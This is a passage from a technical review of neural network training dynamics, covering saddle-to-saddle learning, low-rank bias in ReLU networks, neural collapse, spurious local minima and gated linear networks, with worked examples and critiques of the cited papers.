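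With a single output, the input-output correlation matrix is a single vector. The strength Γ is the length of this vector, which is also its only singular value, so Γ replaces the s of the linear theory. If the target is a sum of several features, their contributions add as vectors and can cancel. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, two equally strong features at right angles have a combined strength √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of one feature. At an angle of 150 degrees, the combined strength is only 0.52 times that of one feature, so escape takes 2.7 times as long. In the experiments, escape times predicted from 1/Γ were off by about 1 per cent on average, whereas formulas that ignored the angles were off by 38 to 49 per cent.

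The researchers tested the dependence on ε by measuring the constant factor at the smallest starting scale for each r from 1 to 6, then using it to predict the times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the measured times. The researchers also used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, with both artificial targets and class labels. After they set the constant from one measurement on MNIST, the formula predicted the remaining times on both datasets. With four small layers, tanh, GELU and SiLU departed from the formula by the same amount, about 10 per cent when the starting scale was 60 per cent of the threshold and 1 per cent when it was 27 per cent. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD gave similar results to gradient flow.

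This strongly supports the law in the conditions it describes, but many practical networks also have skip connections, which carry the signal around some layers. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer linear and ReLU networks from small weights and found that those with connections skipping more layers learned faster. With two layers skipped, the network behaved like a two-layer one, because the skipped weights could stay near zero while the first and last layers grew. This suggests that only the layers with small weights that the signal cannot bypass should be counted. The extreme delays in the table may therefore be rare in transformers, whose layers all have skip connections.

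The theorem covers training only up to the first escape. It does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, or networks with several outputs, or targets for which Γ = 0, such as x² when the inputs are symmetric around zero.

### Where the stages disappear

Tanh networks show that reaching the first drop does not guarantee staged learning. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost z, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one and develops rank-one weights. Units with proportional incoming weights can merge into one in a linear or ReLU network, but in a tanh network they can merge only while their inputs are small. At z = 0.01, tanh(2z) and 2·tanh(z) agree to four significant figures, but at z = 1 they are 0.96 and 1.52. Once the weights have grown, the rank-one pattern no longer defines an invariant manifold, and nothing steers the network towards a saddle of effective width 1. Zhang and colleagues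 conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, and their theory makes no prediction after the first drop. The same holds for sine units. Curvature alone does not cause the failure, since units that compute z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero, did go through the stages. In that case the separation is between units, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero whatever the activation does at larger values.

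Staged learning can also disappear when a network has only one output. Rawal and DeWeese trained networks on targets made of several nonlinear features and found that the networks began learning the features together as they left the first saddle. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 1, the network's overlaps with them keep the ratio 3:1 as they grow. A linear network with two outputs, by contrast, learns a mode of strength 3 before a mode of strength 1. The difference comes from the number of outputs rather than the nonlinearity. With one output, the correlation between input and target is a single vector, so there is only one direction to learn at first, and a linear network with one output would also leave the origin just once.

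After learning the best linear function of its inputs, a nonlinear network, unlike a linear one, may still have something left to learn, and how much depends on the target. For tanh features of uncorrelated Gaussian inputs along perpendicular directions, the best linear function explains 93 per cent of the target's variance. Any further stages must come from learning the remaining 7 per cent, and the theory does not predict whether the network learns that part feature by feature. Targets with a smaller linear part would be a harder test of whether the features ever separate.

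Large starting weights generally remove the stages in every architecture, because large random weights are far from all the manifolds of low effective width. The change is gradual. At intermediate scales the plateaus fade but the network still learns roughly in order of increasing complexity, so learning can be ordered even when the loss curve is smooth. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance between the starting weights and these manifolds determines how much feature learning occurs. This one measure would then account for the effects of scale, rank and imbalance between layers, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture across architectures.

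### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer a rival account of two-layer networks with small starting weights. Where Zhang and colleagues describe the geometry of the loss, this account is an algorithm that predicts the order, time and size of each drop. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones, and repeats two steps:

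1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the current error. The strength of that correlation is its utility. The neuron meanwhile grows at a rate proportional to its utility, too small to affect the output.
2. The first dormant neuron to reach size 1 becomes active. All the active neurons then minimise the loss together, and the error that remains sets the utilities for the next round.

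The wait for a neuron of starting size a and constant utility is proportional to ln(1/a) when its output is a product of two weights, and to 1/a − 1 when its output is a product of three. These are the second and third cases of the escape-time law, because in both theories the wait depends on how many small factors must grow together.

The algorithm has been proved to match gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks. As the starting weights shrink to zero, its sequence of saddles and jump times converges to the one that Pesme and Flammarion derived. The algorithm also captures how the sequence depends on its history, because each dormant neuron carries its accumulated utility into the next round. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the next saddle generally depends only on the current one, but in diagonal networks it can also depend on earlier ones.

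Fully connected linear networks fit this theory less well. Because all the hidden units share each mode, Kunin and colleagues had to replace neurons with perpendicular directions, and they only conjecture that the network then learns one rank at a time. The conjecture assumes that at each stage the network reaches the best possible fit of its current rank, which conflicts with an earlier example. A mode with s = 3 and input variance 30 reduces the loss by 0.15, and a mode with s = 1 and input variance 1 reduces it by 0.5, so the best rank-one fit uses the second mode. Yet the network learns the s = 3 mode first. The conjecture agreed well with simulations on other data, so it may hold only when the network learns modes in order of how much they reduce the loss. Which saddle of a given rank the network visits when inputs are correlated remains an open problem.

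The algorithm's best results are for models with no linear equivalent, such as an attention-only transformer without softmax that learns to do linear regression on examples in its input. Each drop in the loss corresponds to one head learning one principal component of the inputs, starting with the strongest, as another group had already shown.

The other is modular addition, in which the network computes the remainder of a + b after division by p. Earlier work had examined the inner workings of trained networks and found that they represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but had not explained why particular frequencies appear when they do. Kunin and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with squared activations, in which each number corresponds to a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. They proved that the utility of a dormant neuron is highest when its weights form a wave at the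 strongest frequency in that pattern. Once the network has learned this frequency, the error no longer contains it, and the next strongest frequency gives the highest utility. In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained three waves of amplitude 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicted that the loss would fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero, and a network with 18 neurons learned the waves in the predicted order, from strongest to weakest. Maximum utility grows with the cube of the amplitude, so from equal starting sizes a wave of half the amplitude takes about eight times as long to emerge. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that all the neurons of one frequency activate together.

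This result goes beyond linear theory because the network has to build its features instead of choosing among its inputs. The network still learns in the same pattern as a linear one, starting with the strongest component of the data and reaching a plateau before each component.

The two frameworks mostly agree, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs as explaining why gradient descent behaves like Kunin and colleagues' algorithm. They differ over tanh. Kunin and colleagues allow any activation that is zero at zero and list tanh as an example, but none of their four worked settings uses it. With tanh, neurons grow exponentially at first, so those with similar starting weights become active almost together. In linear networks, the analysis can use shared directions instead of individual neurons, but tanh has no such substitute once the weights are large. A simulation that compared the second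 drop in loss that the algorithm predicts with the one in a trained tanh network would show which account is right.

The algorithm has been worked out only for two-layer networks. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves do not always show visible steps, and they suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. If so, researchers could not confirm or refute staged learning in a large network from the loss alone, and would have to follow individual features during training.

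## Low rank in nonlinear networks

In matrix factorisation, learning in stages usually leads to a solution of low rank. ReLU networks can also learn in stages, but they do not always end at low rank, even when a low-rank solution exists. The clearest counterexample is very small. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs,

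f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx),

trained by gradient flow on two examples with squared error. The two input vectors have length 1 and are more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart. The targets also have length 1 and point in independent directions.

### A rank-one solution that training misses

The output matrix V must have rank 2, because a rank-1 matrix cannot produce two independent targets. In a linear network W would need rank 2 as well, but the ReLU makes rank 1 possible. Suppose the inputs are (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5), which are 120 degrees apart, and the rows of W are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first hidden unit then outputs 0.87 for the first input and 0 for the second, and the second unit does the reverse. Dividing the targets by 0.87 and using them as the columns of V fits both examples exactly. Timor and colleagues proved that a solution of this kind exists for any two inputs that point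 in different directions.

They also proved that if gradient flow from small starting weights reaches zero loss, W has rank 2 rather than rank 1. An input changes a ReLU unit's weights only if it activates the unit, and the change is always a multiple of that input. In a rank-one solution, the rows of W point in opposite directions and each unit responds to only one input. But the weights of such a unit can move only parallel to its input, so from a start near zero they end up pointing almost the same way as the input. In the example, the rows end about 120 degrees apart, whereas rank one requires 180. If a unit responds to both inputs at first and later stops responding to one, its weights end up pointing between the two inputs, which makes the angle between the rows even smaller.

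The resulting matrix can still be close to rank one. Its closeness can be measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and which equals 1 only for a rank-one matrix. If the rows of W end up equal to the two inputs, the stable rank is 1.97 for inputs 91 degrees apart, 1.33 for 120 degrees and 1.01 for 170 degrees. The theorem therefore matters most when the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

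Timor and colleagues tested such a case, with inputs about 90.6 degrees apart and starting weights of length 0.0001. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and none of those ended close to rank one. Many of the other runs failed because a unit that starts inactive on both inputs receives no gradient, so its weights never change. With these inputs, at least one of the two units starts that way in about 43 per cent of runs.

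Two examples and two hidden units are enough to refute a general claim, but they provide little evidence about large networks. The rank-one solution also has larger weights. With inputs 120 degrees apart, its squared weights sum to at least 4.62, compared with 4 for the solution whose rows equal the inputs. Minimising the weights in this shallow network therefore does not minimise the rank.

### Small weights and low rank in deep networks

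In deep networks, minimising the weight norm also favours low rank. Timor and colleagues considered ReLU networks with one non-negative output that fit the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data and no layer has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) above B. Adding layers with a single unit each and rescaling the rest gives a network with K layers that computes the same function, in which no layer has a norm above B^(k/K). The layers of the minimum-norm network with K layers all have the same norm, so they satisfy this bound too. The bound approaches 1 as K grows. If some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, the layers together cannot shrink the signal, so their largest singular values must average at least 1. The ratio of largest singular value to Frobenius norm therefore averages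 at least B^(−k/K) over the layers.

With k = 3 and B = 5, this lower limit is 0.62 for 10 layers and 0.95 for 100. For a single matrix, a ratio of 0.62 would give a stable rank of 2.6, and a ratio of 0.95 would give 1.1. The bound does not depend on the width, and it holds even if the weights of the original three-layer network have high rank.

A similar theorem covers classification with the logistic loss, for networks with the largest possible margin relative to the size of their weights. The limit on the ratio in this case is 0.71, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2, because the added layers need two units to pass both positive and negative values through the ReLU.

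Both theorems describe the best possible weights, which training may not reach. Weight decay pushes towards small weights, but without it Timor and colleagues knew of no result showing that gradient flow on squared error finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For classification, the theory guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for maximum margin. The bounds also apply to an average across layers, so a few layers may still have high rank.

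### No formula for a single ReLU unit

For diagonal linear networks, Woodworth and colleagues derived the function that gradient flow minimises among the perfect fits. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no useful function of this kind exists even for a single ReLU unit, f(x) = ReLU(w·x), trained from zero. If the activation is strictly increasing, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, as in a one-layer linear model. This result fails for the ReLU because it is flat for negative inputs.

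Their example has three training inputs: (3, −1, 0) with target 16, (4, 2, 0) with target 18, and (0, γ, γ) with target 0. The weights (5, −1, 0) fit all three and have the smallest norm. Changing the last weight to any other value below 1 also gives a perfect fit, because the third input still does not activate the unit. The table shows where training ends.

| γ | Final value of the last weight |
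|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training the middle weight rises above zero, so the third input activates the unit and the error on that input pushes the last two weights down. Later the middle weight falls towards −1, the third input stops activating the unit, and the last weight stops changing.

The same weights fit the data for every positive γ. If training always minimised some function of the weights, that function would have to take the same value at all three end points, since each would minimise it over the same set. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to show that the function must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so it cannot distinguish between solutions. If the unit also has a trainable output weight, such a function can depend only on the balance between the two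 layers.

The lack of an exact rule may matter little in practice. Vardi and Shamir also proved that the norm of the weights is at most twice the smallest possible, and in their example it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1 per cent. The theorem rules out an exact rule that holds for every dataset, but Timor and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out a tendency towards low rank on most datasets. Restricting the data can also restore an exact rule. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a proof that two-layer ReLU networks with suitable starting weights reach the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are all perpendicular to one another.

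### Bottleneck rank

The rank of a weight matrix may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a linear network, the rank of the end-to-end matrix is the smallest number of units a hidden layer needs for the network to compute the function. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends this idea to nonlinear functions. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the input to k numbers, h maps those numbers to the output, and both are continuous and piecewise linear, like the functions that ReLU networks compute.

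The function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, |x₁ + x₂|) has bottleneck rank 1, because both outputs depend only on the sum of the inputs. Its outputs form a V in the plane, which no rank-one matrix could produce.

An alternative is the Jacobian rank, the largest rank of the matrix of derivatives at any input. It is never above the bottleneck rank but can be below it. One example is the function that shrinks the larger of two coordinates to the size of the smaller one and keeps both signs, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 1) and (1, −2) becomes (1, −1). (Jacot's printed formula swaps the two cases, which would make the function jump at the axes.) Near almost every input the output moves along a single line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the outputs together form an X, and any continuous map from an X to a line sends at least two of its points to the same place, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

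Jacot studied the smallest sum of squared weights with which an L-layer network can compute a function. As L grows, this sum divided by L approaches a limit between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be written as h(g(x)), where g outputs k numbers. A very deep network can compute g in its first few layers, copy the k numbers from layer to layer, and compute h in its last few. Each copying layer adds k to the sum, so these layers eventually account for nearly all of it. Jacot conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank. Similarly, in deep linear networks, the weight decay penalty approaches a multiple of the ordinary rank.

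Unlike a linear function of low rank, which can fit only some datasets, a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite dataset, because g can map each input to its own point on a line and h can trace a curve through all the targets. Jacot proved that at very large depth, the weights with the lowest penalised loss therefore compute a function of approximately rank 1, whatever the true rank. More data makes a rank-1 fit harder, because the curve must pass through more targets. If the true function has rank 4, the length of the shortest path through N targets grows as N^(3/4), so a hundred times as many examples make it about 32 times as long, and the function must be correspondingly steep. Jacot expects the network with the lowest penalised loss to have the true rank in an intermediate range of depths, which is wider for larger datasets.

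In a test with 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, the middle layers of a 13-layer ReLU network had representations of approximately rank 4, and the ReLU had almost no effect in those layers. Jacot never saw gradient descent underestimate the true rank, even in very deep networks, probably because training stopped at one of many local minima. The theory of the lowest-loss weights therefore predicts a stronger bias towards low rank than Jacot observed in training.

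### Leaving the origin

Small starting weights can also lead to low rank. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot analysed how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at the origin. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size. They settle into one of several escape directions, then grow along it at a speed that depends on the direction.

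Their main theorem shows that, in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers have weights and activations of approximately rank one, and the ReLU barely changes the activations there. According to the abstract, the largest singular value at layer ℓ, counted from the input, is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which would be a factor of 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81. The theorem proves this rate only up to a constant that depends on the data, and only beyond a certain layer. Even if that constant is 1, the bound still allows the smaller singular values to account for 89 per cent of the sum of squares at layer 100, so the theorem establishes a trend with depth but is too weak to show that the effect is large.

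The argument resembles the one for minimum-norm networks. When the total size of the weights is fixed, the average layer has a Frobenius norm of 1, and such a layer preserves a signal's strength only if it is rank one and aligned with the signal. A network that escapes quickly can't lose much signal in many layers, so most layers must be close to rank one. Once the activations at one layer are close to rank one, those at all later layers are too.

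In deep linear networks, every layer of the fastest escape direction has rank one, but in nonlinear networks the early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight inputs evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank-one weights has a speed of about 0.414. A rank-two first layer, with four units pointing along the positive and negative axes, allows a speed of 0.5. In simulations, wider networks found this faster direction more often.

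On MNIST, a six-layer ReLU network developed one dominant singular value in every layer after leaving the origin, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second emerged towards the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the bottleneck rank rises from one saddle to the next, as the ordinary rank does in linear networks, but the proof covers only the first escape. The plateaus were clearer with six layers than with four, so a ReLU network may need both depth and small starting weights for a low-rank bias. The two-layer counterexample of Timor and colleagues is consistent with this, since it has no deeper layers where low rank could emerge.

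### Neural collapse against lower rank

In classification, the final representation often shows neural collapse, in which each class contracts to its mean and the class means spread out at equal angles. With K classes, this arrangement has rank K − 1, or K in models without bias terms. The question is whether depth favours this arrangement or one of lower rank.

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) models the last few layers of a ReLU network with weight decay, treating the features that enter those layers as free parameters. It proves that neural collapse does not minimise the loss when the model has at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, by constructing a solution with lower loss.

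For ten classes, the construction labels each class with a different one of the ten pairs of numbers from 1 to 5. In the middle layers, each hidden unit responds to the classes whose pair contains one particular number, so the ten class means have rank 5. Each unit in the last hidden layer also has its own pair. Before the ReLU, its value is positive for the three classes that share no number with that pair and zero or negative for the other seven. After the ReLU, the class means have rank 10 again, so the output layer can separate all ten classes. With 1,000 classes, the same construction needs a rank of only about 45 in the middle layers.

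Súkeník and colleagues proved that part of neural collapse still occurs in the best solution, where the last-layer features of each class contract to a point. Only the even spacing of the class means is suboptimal.

They attributed the low rank to weight decay, but *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) shows that depth has the same effect without any penalty on the weights. In its deep linear model, training with the cross-entropy loss tends to increase the margin relative to the size of the weights. If a layer has a Frobenius norm of 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each is 1/√r, which is 0.33 for rank 9 and 0.71 for rank 2. Multiplying many such layers therefore shrinks the signal much faster when their rank is high.

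The table compares the margins of three arrangements of ten classes when the free features and each of the L weight matrices have norm 1. In the rank-5 arrangement, the classes form five pairs, and the two classes in each pair point in opposite directions. In the rank-2 arrangement, the classes form a regular polygon.

| Weight matrices L | Neural collapse, rank 9 | Opposite pairs, rank 5 | Polygon, rank 2 |
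|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

Neural collapse is the best solution with one weight matrix, but the paper proves that it is not with two matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry conditions, the polygon is best.

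Neural collapse is still common in practice, and the theory offers several reasons. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that it remains a local optimum, so training that comes close enough will stay there. It also proves that in a very wide network with small random weights, the class scores initially grow in the pattern of neural collapse. Because the modes start out nearly equal, the feedback that favours the strongest one has little to amplify. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, argue that neural collapse occupies more of the loss surface than competing solutions do. In Súkeník and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay, a high learning rate and a narrow network led to low-rank solutions, while the opposite settings often led to neural collapse.

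Tests on real images are consistent with this. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* tests ResNet-20, a convolutional network with skip connections, with extra ReLU layers added at the end. With one added layer, the effective rank of the average class scores was about 9 for the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, as neural collapse predicts. This rank fell as the number of added layers grew and generally rose with their width. Depth had a stronger effect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

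The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Depth makes lower-rank solutions better on the training objective, but other features of training often prevent the network from reaching them. A better objective value also does not guarantee a better classifier. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower effective rank generally did worse on new images. Low-rank solutions produce larger scores, and so more confident predictions, but they place the classes closer together in angle.

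### Measurements in trained networks

Huh and colleagues provided early evidence of low rank in nonlinear networks in 2021. As Súkeník and colleagues summarise it, the similarity matrix of the next-to-last layer had a lower effective rank in deeper networks, both before and after training. A product of many random matrices already favours a few directions, so low rank in a trained deep network may come partly from initialisation rather than training.

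Yunis's thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), whose measurements first appeared in 2024, tracked the singular values of the weight matrices during training in a convolutional image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Large singular values grew fastest, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell. Performance stayed close to that of the full network when the smaller half of the singular values was removed from every matrix except the last.

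These results match the linear theory's prediction but not the mechanism it proposes. The layers of balanced linear networks are aligned, but Yunis found no alignment at the start of training and only weak alignment afterwards, which faded in some networks. Weight decay lowered the rank further, and training on random labels gave higher rank in the middle layers than training on true labels. The data and weight decay therefore both affect the rank, and neither result isolates the effect of depth.

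Low rank can also be a sign that training has failed. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 small networks, most of them nonlinear, to imitate a linear function from 32 examples. They tracked the stable rank of the activations in the layer where it was lowest. In 43 per cent of runs it stayed above 1.5 at every measurement. In 27 per cent the activations of at least one layer were stuck at rank one, usually from the first measurement on, and fewer than 1 per cent of these runs reached a training loss below 0.001. Another 5 per cent fell to low rank and recovered, and 83 per cent of those reached a loss below 0.001.

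These percentages depend on the mix of depths, optimisers and activations in the experiment, and many of the failures involved plain SGD. Even so, the rank at the end of training alone does not distinguish a network that found a simple solution from one that never moved away from a saddle. Telling them apart also requires the training loss and how the rank changed during training.

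## What linear networks cannot show

Plateaus and low rank partly carry over to nonlinear networks. Other properties of neural networks have no linear counterpart, because only two averages of the data affect how a deep linear network trains with squared error.

### Why two matrices are enough

Let W be the end-to-end matrix. Half the average squared error expands to

½·avg‖y − Wx‖² = ½·avg‖y‖² − tr(WΣ_yxᵀ) + ½·tr(WΣ_xWᵀ),

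where avg is the average over the examples and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term ½·avg‖y‖² does not contain W, so it has no effect on the gradient. The other terms depend on the data only through the input correlation matrix Σ_x and the input-output correlation matrix Σ_yx. By the chain rule, the gradient for any layer is Σ_yx − WΣ_x multiplied by the weights of the other layers, so the same holds at every depth.

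Two datasets with the same two matrices therefore produce the same weights at every step, if training starts from the same point and uses the whole dataset each time. The same is true with finite step sizes, momentum, Adam and weight decay, since they use only the weights and the gradients. With small batches the weights can differ, because each batch has its own pair of matrices. Other losses, such as the logistic loss, depend on more than these two matrices, but the trained function is still linear.

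Two datasets share the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first has the target x₁, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. The second has the target x₁ + x₁x₂, which gives 2, 0, −2 and 0. In both, Σ_x is the identity matrix and Σ_yx is (1, 0), so a linear network of any depth follows the same path on both and ends at f(x) = x₁. The loss on the second dataset stays ½ higher throughout training.

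### The XOR task

If the target on the same four inputs is x₁x₂ alone, the task is exclusive or (XOR), in which the answer depends on whether the two inputs agree. The correlation of the target with x₁ is the average of x₁²x₂, which equals the average of x₂, and that is zero. The correlation with x₂ is zero for the same reason. So Σ_yx vanishes, and the loss for end-to-end coefficients w is

½ + ½|w|².

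The loss is smallest at w = 0, where the network outputs 0 for every input. Training can only shrink the coefficients, and adding layers or units does not change the minimum. A bias term does not help, because the average target is also zero.

Four ReLU units are enough to solve the task exactly:

x₁x₂ = ½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)].

As with the parity problems of Nam and colleagues, a linear network can learn this task only if it receives x₁x₂ as an extra input.

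### Depth and memorisation

Depth can also increase what a nonlinear network is able to compute. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, give an example that uses ReLU networks without bias terms. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a network with two weight layers computes a linear function plus an even function, meaning one with the same value at x and −x. An odd function changes sign between x and −x, so its even part must be zero. The only odd functions that such a network can compute are therefore linear. A third layer removes this restriction. The function

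g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

is odd, with g(2, 1) = 1 and g(−2, −1) = −1. It is not linear, because g(1, 2) and g(3, 3) are both 0, whereas a linear function would give g(3, 3) = 1. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), leaky ReLU, GELU and hard SiLU also split into a linear and an even part, so two-layer networks built from them without biases have the same restriction.

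A linear network cannot memorise arbitrary labels when examples outnumber input dimensions. With d input dimensions, its predictions for n training examples lie in a space of at most d dimensions. For random labels of 1 and −1, the best linear fit accounts for d/n of the sum of squares on average. With 1,000 examples and 100 input dimensions, that is 10 per cent, however wide or deep the network, while a wide enough ReLU network can fit every label. Linear networks can therefore model the fitting of noise only when there are at least as many input dimensions as examples.

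### Bad local minima

Some theorems about linear networks become false once nonlinear units are added. According to the landscape theorems, every local minimum of a deep linear network's squared loss is global. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a sum of k ReLU units with all output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the targets come from a network of the same form with orthonormal weight vectors, so a perfect fit exists. The paper proves that the loss still has local minima that are not global for every k from 6 to 20.

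Safran and Shamir's proof is computer-assisted. They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished, then used exact arithmetic to verify that the loss there curved upwards in every direction and was clearly above zero. A Taylor expansion then shows that a true local minimum lies very close by. In the one they found for k = 6, five units nearly match five of the target units, while the sixth points away from the remaining target unit. The ReLU is responsible for these minima, because without it the model depends only on the sum of the weight vectors and its loss is convex.

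Gradient descent often gets trapped in these minima. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended in one.

| Units in the target network | Same number of units | One extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 49.1 |

In networks of up to 20 units, no run with two or more extra units got trapped in a spurious minimum. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later proved that adding a few units turns several infinite families of these minima into saddles.

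The trapped networks with ten units still had an average loss of only 0.022, while the best combination of a linear function and a constant has a loss of about 0.45 on the same task. The example shows that the theorem fails for nonlinear networks, but it does not show that bad minima are a serious obstacle in networks with more units than the task requires.

### Balance between layers

Most of the linear theory of low rank and representation depends on gradient flow conserving W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. With nonlinear units, the balance between layers drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit with activation σ. The escape-time law requires only that this quantity be small, but exact conservation for all data requires it to be zero for every z. That holds only if σ has a constant slope on each side of zero, as in linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU units.

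Suppose a single tanh unit, f(x) = v·tanh(wx), trains by gradient flow on one example with x = 1. Dividing the equation for v by the one for w shows that training conserves v² − sinh²(w), whereas a linear network would conserve v² − w². If both weights start at 0.1, they would stay equal in a linear network. With a target of 1, the tanh unit ends at w ≈ 1.06 and v ≈ 1.27, so v² − w² rises from 0 to 0.49. With a target of 10, it ends at w ≈ 3.00 and v ≈ 10.05, and v² − w² reaches 92. The quantity conserved by the tanh unit depends on x, so this law fails when the training inputs differ in size.

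Only part of the conservation law holds for ReLU networks. For each unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, v² − |w|² stays constant. But the off-diagonal entries of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which compare pairs of units, generally change unless both units are active on the same inputs. Adjacent layers can therefore develop different singular values even if they start balanced.

### Between linear and nonlinear

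These failures compare two end points. An activation that changes gradually from one to the other can show where the linear picture breaks down. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020) had used a family of leaky ReLUs running from the identity to the ReLU to study the same kind of model as Safran and Shamir. Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, uses a smooth activation σ such as tanh and sets

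h(z) = (1 − c)z + c·σ(z),

where c runs from 0 (linear) to 1 (fully nonlinear). The network has d inputs, m hidden units and one output, and only the first-layer weights are trained.

At c = 0, the loss depends on those weights only through d combinations. With five inputs and ten units, the loss curves along 5 of the 50 weight directions and is flat along the other 45. Weight decay adds a small upward curvature to every direction, which leaves a single minimum. Increasing c can lower the curvature along one of those 45 directions until it reaches zero. Beyond that threshold the old minimum is a saddle, and for tanh a nearly symmetric pair of new minima replaces it. In a tanh network of this size, Alexander found the threshold at c ≈ 0.72.

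The threshold rises with width, because each unit in a wider network receives a smaller input and tanh stays closer to linear. If the threshold exceeds 1, the minimum persists even in the fully nonlinear network. This suggests that a wide network with weight decay can keep a landscape like a linear network's near that minimum, while a narrow one cannot. Without weight decay the threshold goes to zero, so even a slight nonlinearity can matter.

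The quantitative claims are less secure. The curvature of a squared loss is the sum of two terms, an average of squares and a term proportional to the remaining error. Along a flat direction, the average of squares is zero at c = 0 and can never be negative, so it cannot begin by falling. Alexander derives the fall from this term and neglects the other. Any initial fall must come from the error that the linear network leaves, so the threshold should depend on how nonlinear the target is. The reported widths also conflict. According to one passage, networks of 20 or more units have no threshold below 1, but a formula in another passage puts the threshold for 20 units at about 0.2. The proof checker Lean has verified the number of flat directions and the effect of weight decay on them, but these results cover only the linear end point.

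### Linear paths with gates

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced gated deep linear networks, which keep the linear equations but add gates that turn each layer or connection on or off for each example. The output is a sum over the open paths from input to output, and each path is a product of weight matrices. The network is linear for a fixed setting of the gates, but different inputs can open different paths, so the overall function can be nonlinear.

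Each path then has its own pair of data matrices, calculated from the examples for which it is open, along with matrices that describe its overlap with other paths. In the XOR task, suppose four paths each open for exactly one input. Their input-output correlations are

¼(1, 1), ¼(−1, 1), ¼(1, −1) and ¼(−1, −1).

These add up to zero, so an ungated linear network learns nothing. With gates they do not cancel, and each path has a mode of strength 0.35 that it can learn as a linear network would.

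Paths that reduce the same error compete, and the fastest learns most of the task. A weight matrix shared by several paths receives a gradient from each, so it tends to learn faster. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race and argue that it favours representations shared between tasks.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses gated networks to describe ReLU networks. A ReLU unit is in effect a linear unit with a gate that opens when its input is positive. Copying every gate from a ReLU network therefore always gives an equivalent gated network, but this explains little. The description is useful when a few gating patterns reproduce the whole course of training.

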